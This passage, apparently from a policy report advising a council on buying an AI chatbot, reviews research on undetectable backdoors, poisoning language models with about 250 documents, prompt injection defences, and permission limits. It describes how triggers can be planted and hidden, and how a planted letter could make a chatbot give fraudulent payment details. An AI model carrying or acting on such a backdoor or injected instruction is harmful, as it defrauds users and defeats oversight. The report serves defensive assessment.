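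Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A buyer therefore needs to know whether the testers had read how the defence worked, as well as how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Testers who try hard enough may find an ordinary weakness before an attacker does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest company that trains a model can plant a backdoor that testers cannot find.

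"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, such as a few pence on the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants the bank would otherwise refuse.

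The proof has two versions, with different assumptions:

- The version for testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers covers any classifier. It assumes that digital signatures are secure, as much of online commerce already does. No tester without the key can then find, in any feasible time, even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the honest one.
- The version for testers who can inspect the whole model and its training data covers only certain simple kinds of model. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers have good reason to think are hard, really are too hard for computers to solve.

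The guarantee holds against any test that runs in a reasonable time, including tests that nobody has invented yet. It shows that such a backdoor is possible, but is not evidence that any supplier has planted one. The version that holds even when the tester can inspect the whole model does not cover large language models.

The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. A company could deliver a classifier that no feasible test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, although every input has an adversarial example close to it. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this, because its theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed added noise as a remedy for backdoors and found that the defender has to know how large the backdoor's changes to the input are. A company that knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor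 that uses larger changes.

Their other remedies are also incomplete. The company could prove that it carried out every training step correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. This would take much more computation than ordinary training, and it suits a supplier that provides only computing power, not one that also designs the model. The bank could train the model a little further to disturb the backdoor, but the researchers built a backdoor that survives this.

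The more recent *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for defenders facing attackers who can only insert mislabelled examples into the training data. If such examples can teach a model to recognise a secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot hide a trigger from such a defender by making it too complex to learn. Experiments on four medium-sized language models agreed with the theory.

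This helps a defender who already has a copy of the model and examples that trigger the backdoor, perhaps from investigating an incident. It does not show how to discover a backdoor. The council has neither the copy nor the examples.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning matters in practice because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

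Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

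The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. They trained one model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and it still refused them otherwise. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. An organisation that retrains a model on its own records therefore cannot rely on a large number of clean records to offset a few poisoned ones.

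These experiments do not show that anyone could take control of a leading commercial model with 250 web pages. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the largest model in the study was small by the standards of the leading developers. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

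Testers have almost no chance of guessing the trigger if it is at all unusual. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Specialists have better methods than guessing, but many need access to the model's internals.

### What re-running an evaluation can show

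To meet the EN 304 223 requirement to re-run evaluations, the council might keep 500 known attacks on file and try them all whenever the supplier replaces its model.

This is worth doing mainly because a bad result is informative. If three of the 500 attacks worked in March and 40 work in June, the council knows something has got worse and can delay the change or ask the supplier to explain. Generalist staff can run the comparison, since they only have to count successes using a rule written beforehand.

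A good result is much weaker evidence. If none of the 500 attacks works, the council can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attacks would work, but a real attacker may use different ones. The supplier may also have trained the new model on the same attacks, especially if they came from a public list, and a fixed test cannot show whether the model learned anything more general. The evaluation also provides almost no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

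Passing the 500 attacks therefore shows much less than passing the algorithm tests in FIPS 140. The council could also spend part of its testing budget on people who have read a full description of the service's defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The council would probably learn more from a few days of their work than from another 500 stored attacks.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

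Even if nobody can prove that a model is safe, an organisation can still limit the damage the model can do. The permission rules in EN 304 223 and the software limits the NCSC recommends do this, and such limits can work even against attacks nobody has thought of.

The council's service, for example, is designed to open only the logged-in resident's files. The login system, not the model, determines whose files those are, so the limit holds even if the model contains one of Goldwasser's backdoors. An assessor has to check that part of the program and confirm there is no other route to the files.

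Suppose that a broad version of the service can reach 40,000 case files, and that an attack on its model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts but exposes every file. The average loss is 40 files per attempt. A narrow version can reach only five files, but 95% of attacks on its model succeed. Its average loss is under five files per attempt, even though attacks succeed 950 times as often.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Like a permission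 limit, this check sits outside the model, where persuasion has no effect. However, the test was easier than the council's problem, because a program can search a reply for a known secret more easily than for another resident's personal data.

Limits of this kind can make a product less useful, as they would with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Programmers also make mistakes, so a permission that looks correct on a list can be wrong in the running system. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an assistant that can read private files and send email can leak the files, so an assessor has to check combinations of permissions as well as individual ones.

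Restricting access to files does not help much when the harm lies in the model's decision. The bank's loan classifier may need access only to the application it is assessing, and a backdoor could still make it approve bad loans. The bank can instead limit the loans that the system can approve without approval from a member of staff. If the limits are 20 loans a day and £5,000 per loan, the most the system can lend to fraudsters in a day is £100,000. An assessor can check both limits without knowing anything about the model, and the bank can decide whether it could bear that loss.

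For the council, the corresponding harm is a wrong answer. A planted letter might lead the chatbot to give a resident a fraudster's bank details for a tax payment, without opening any file the resident is not entitled to see. The council could have ordinary code insert payment details and appeal deadlines from a fixed record and block any others the model writes. General advice is harder to protect because the model has to write it afresh for each resident, and a misleading sentence about whether an appeal is worth making would not violate any permissions.
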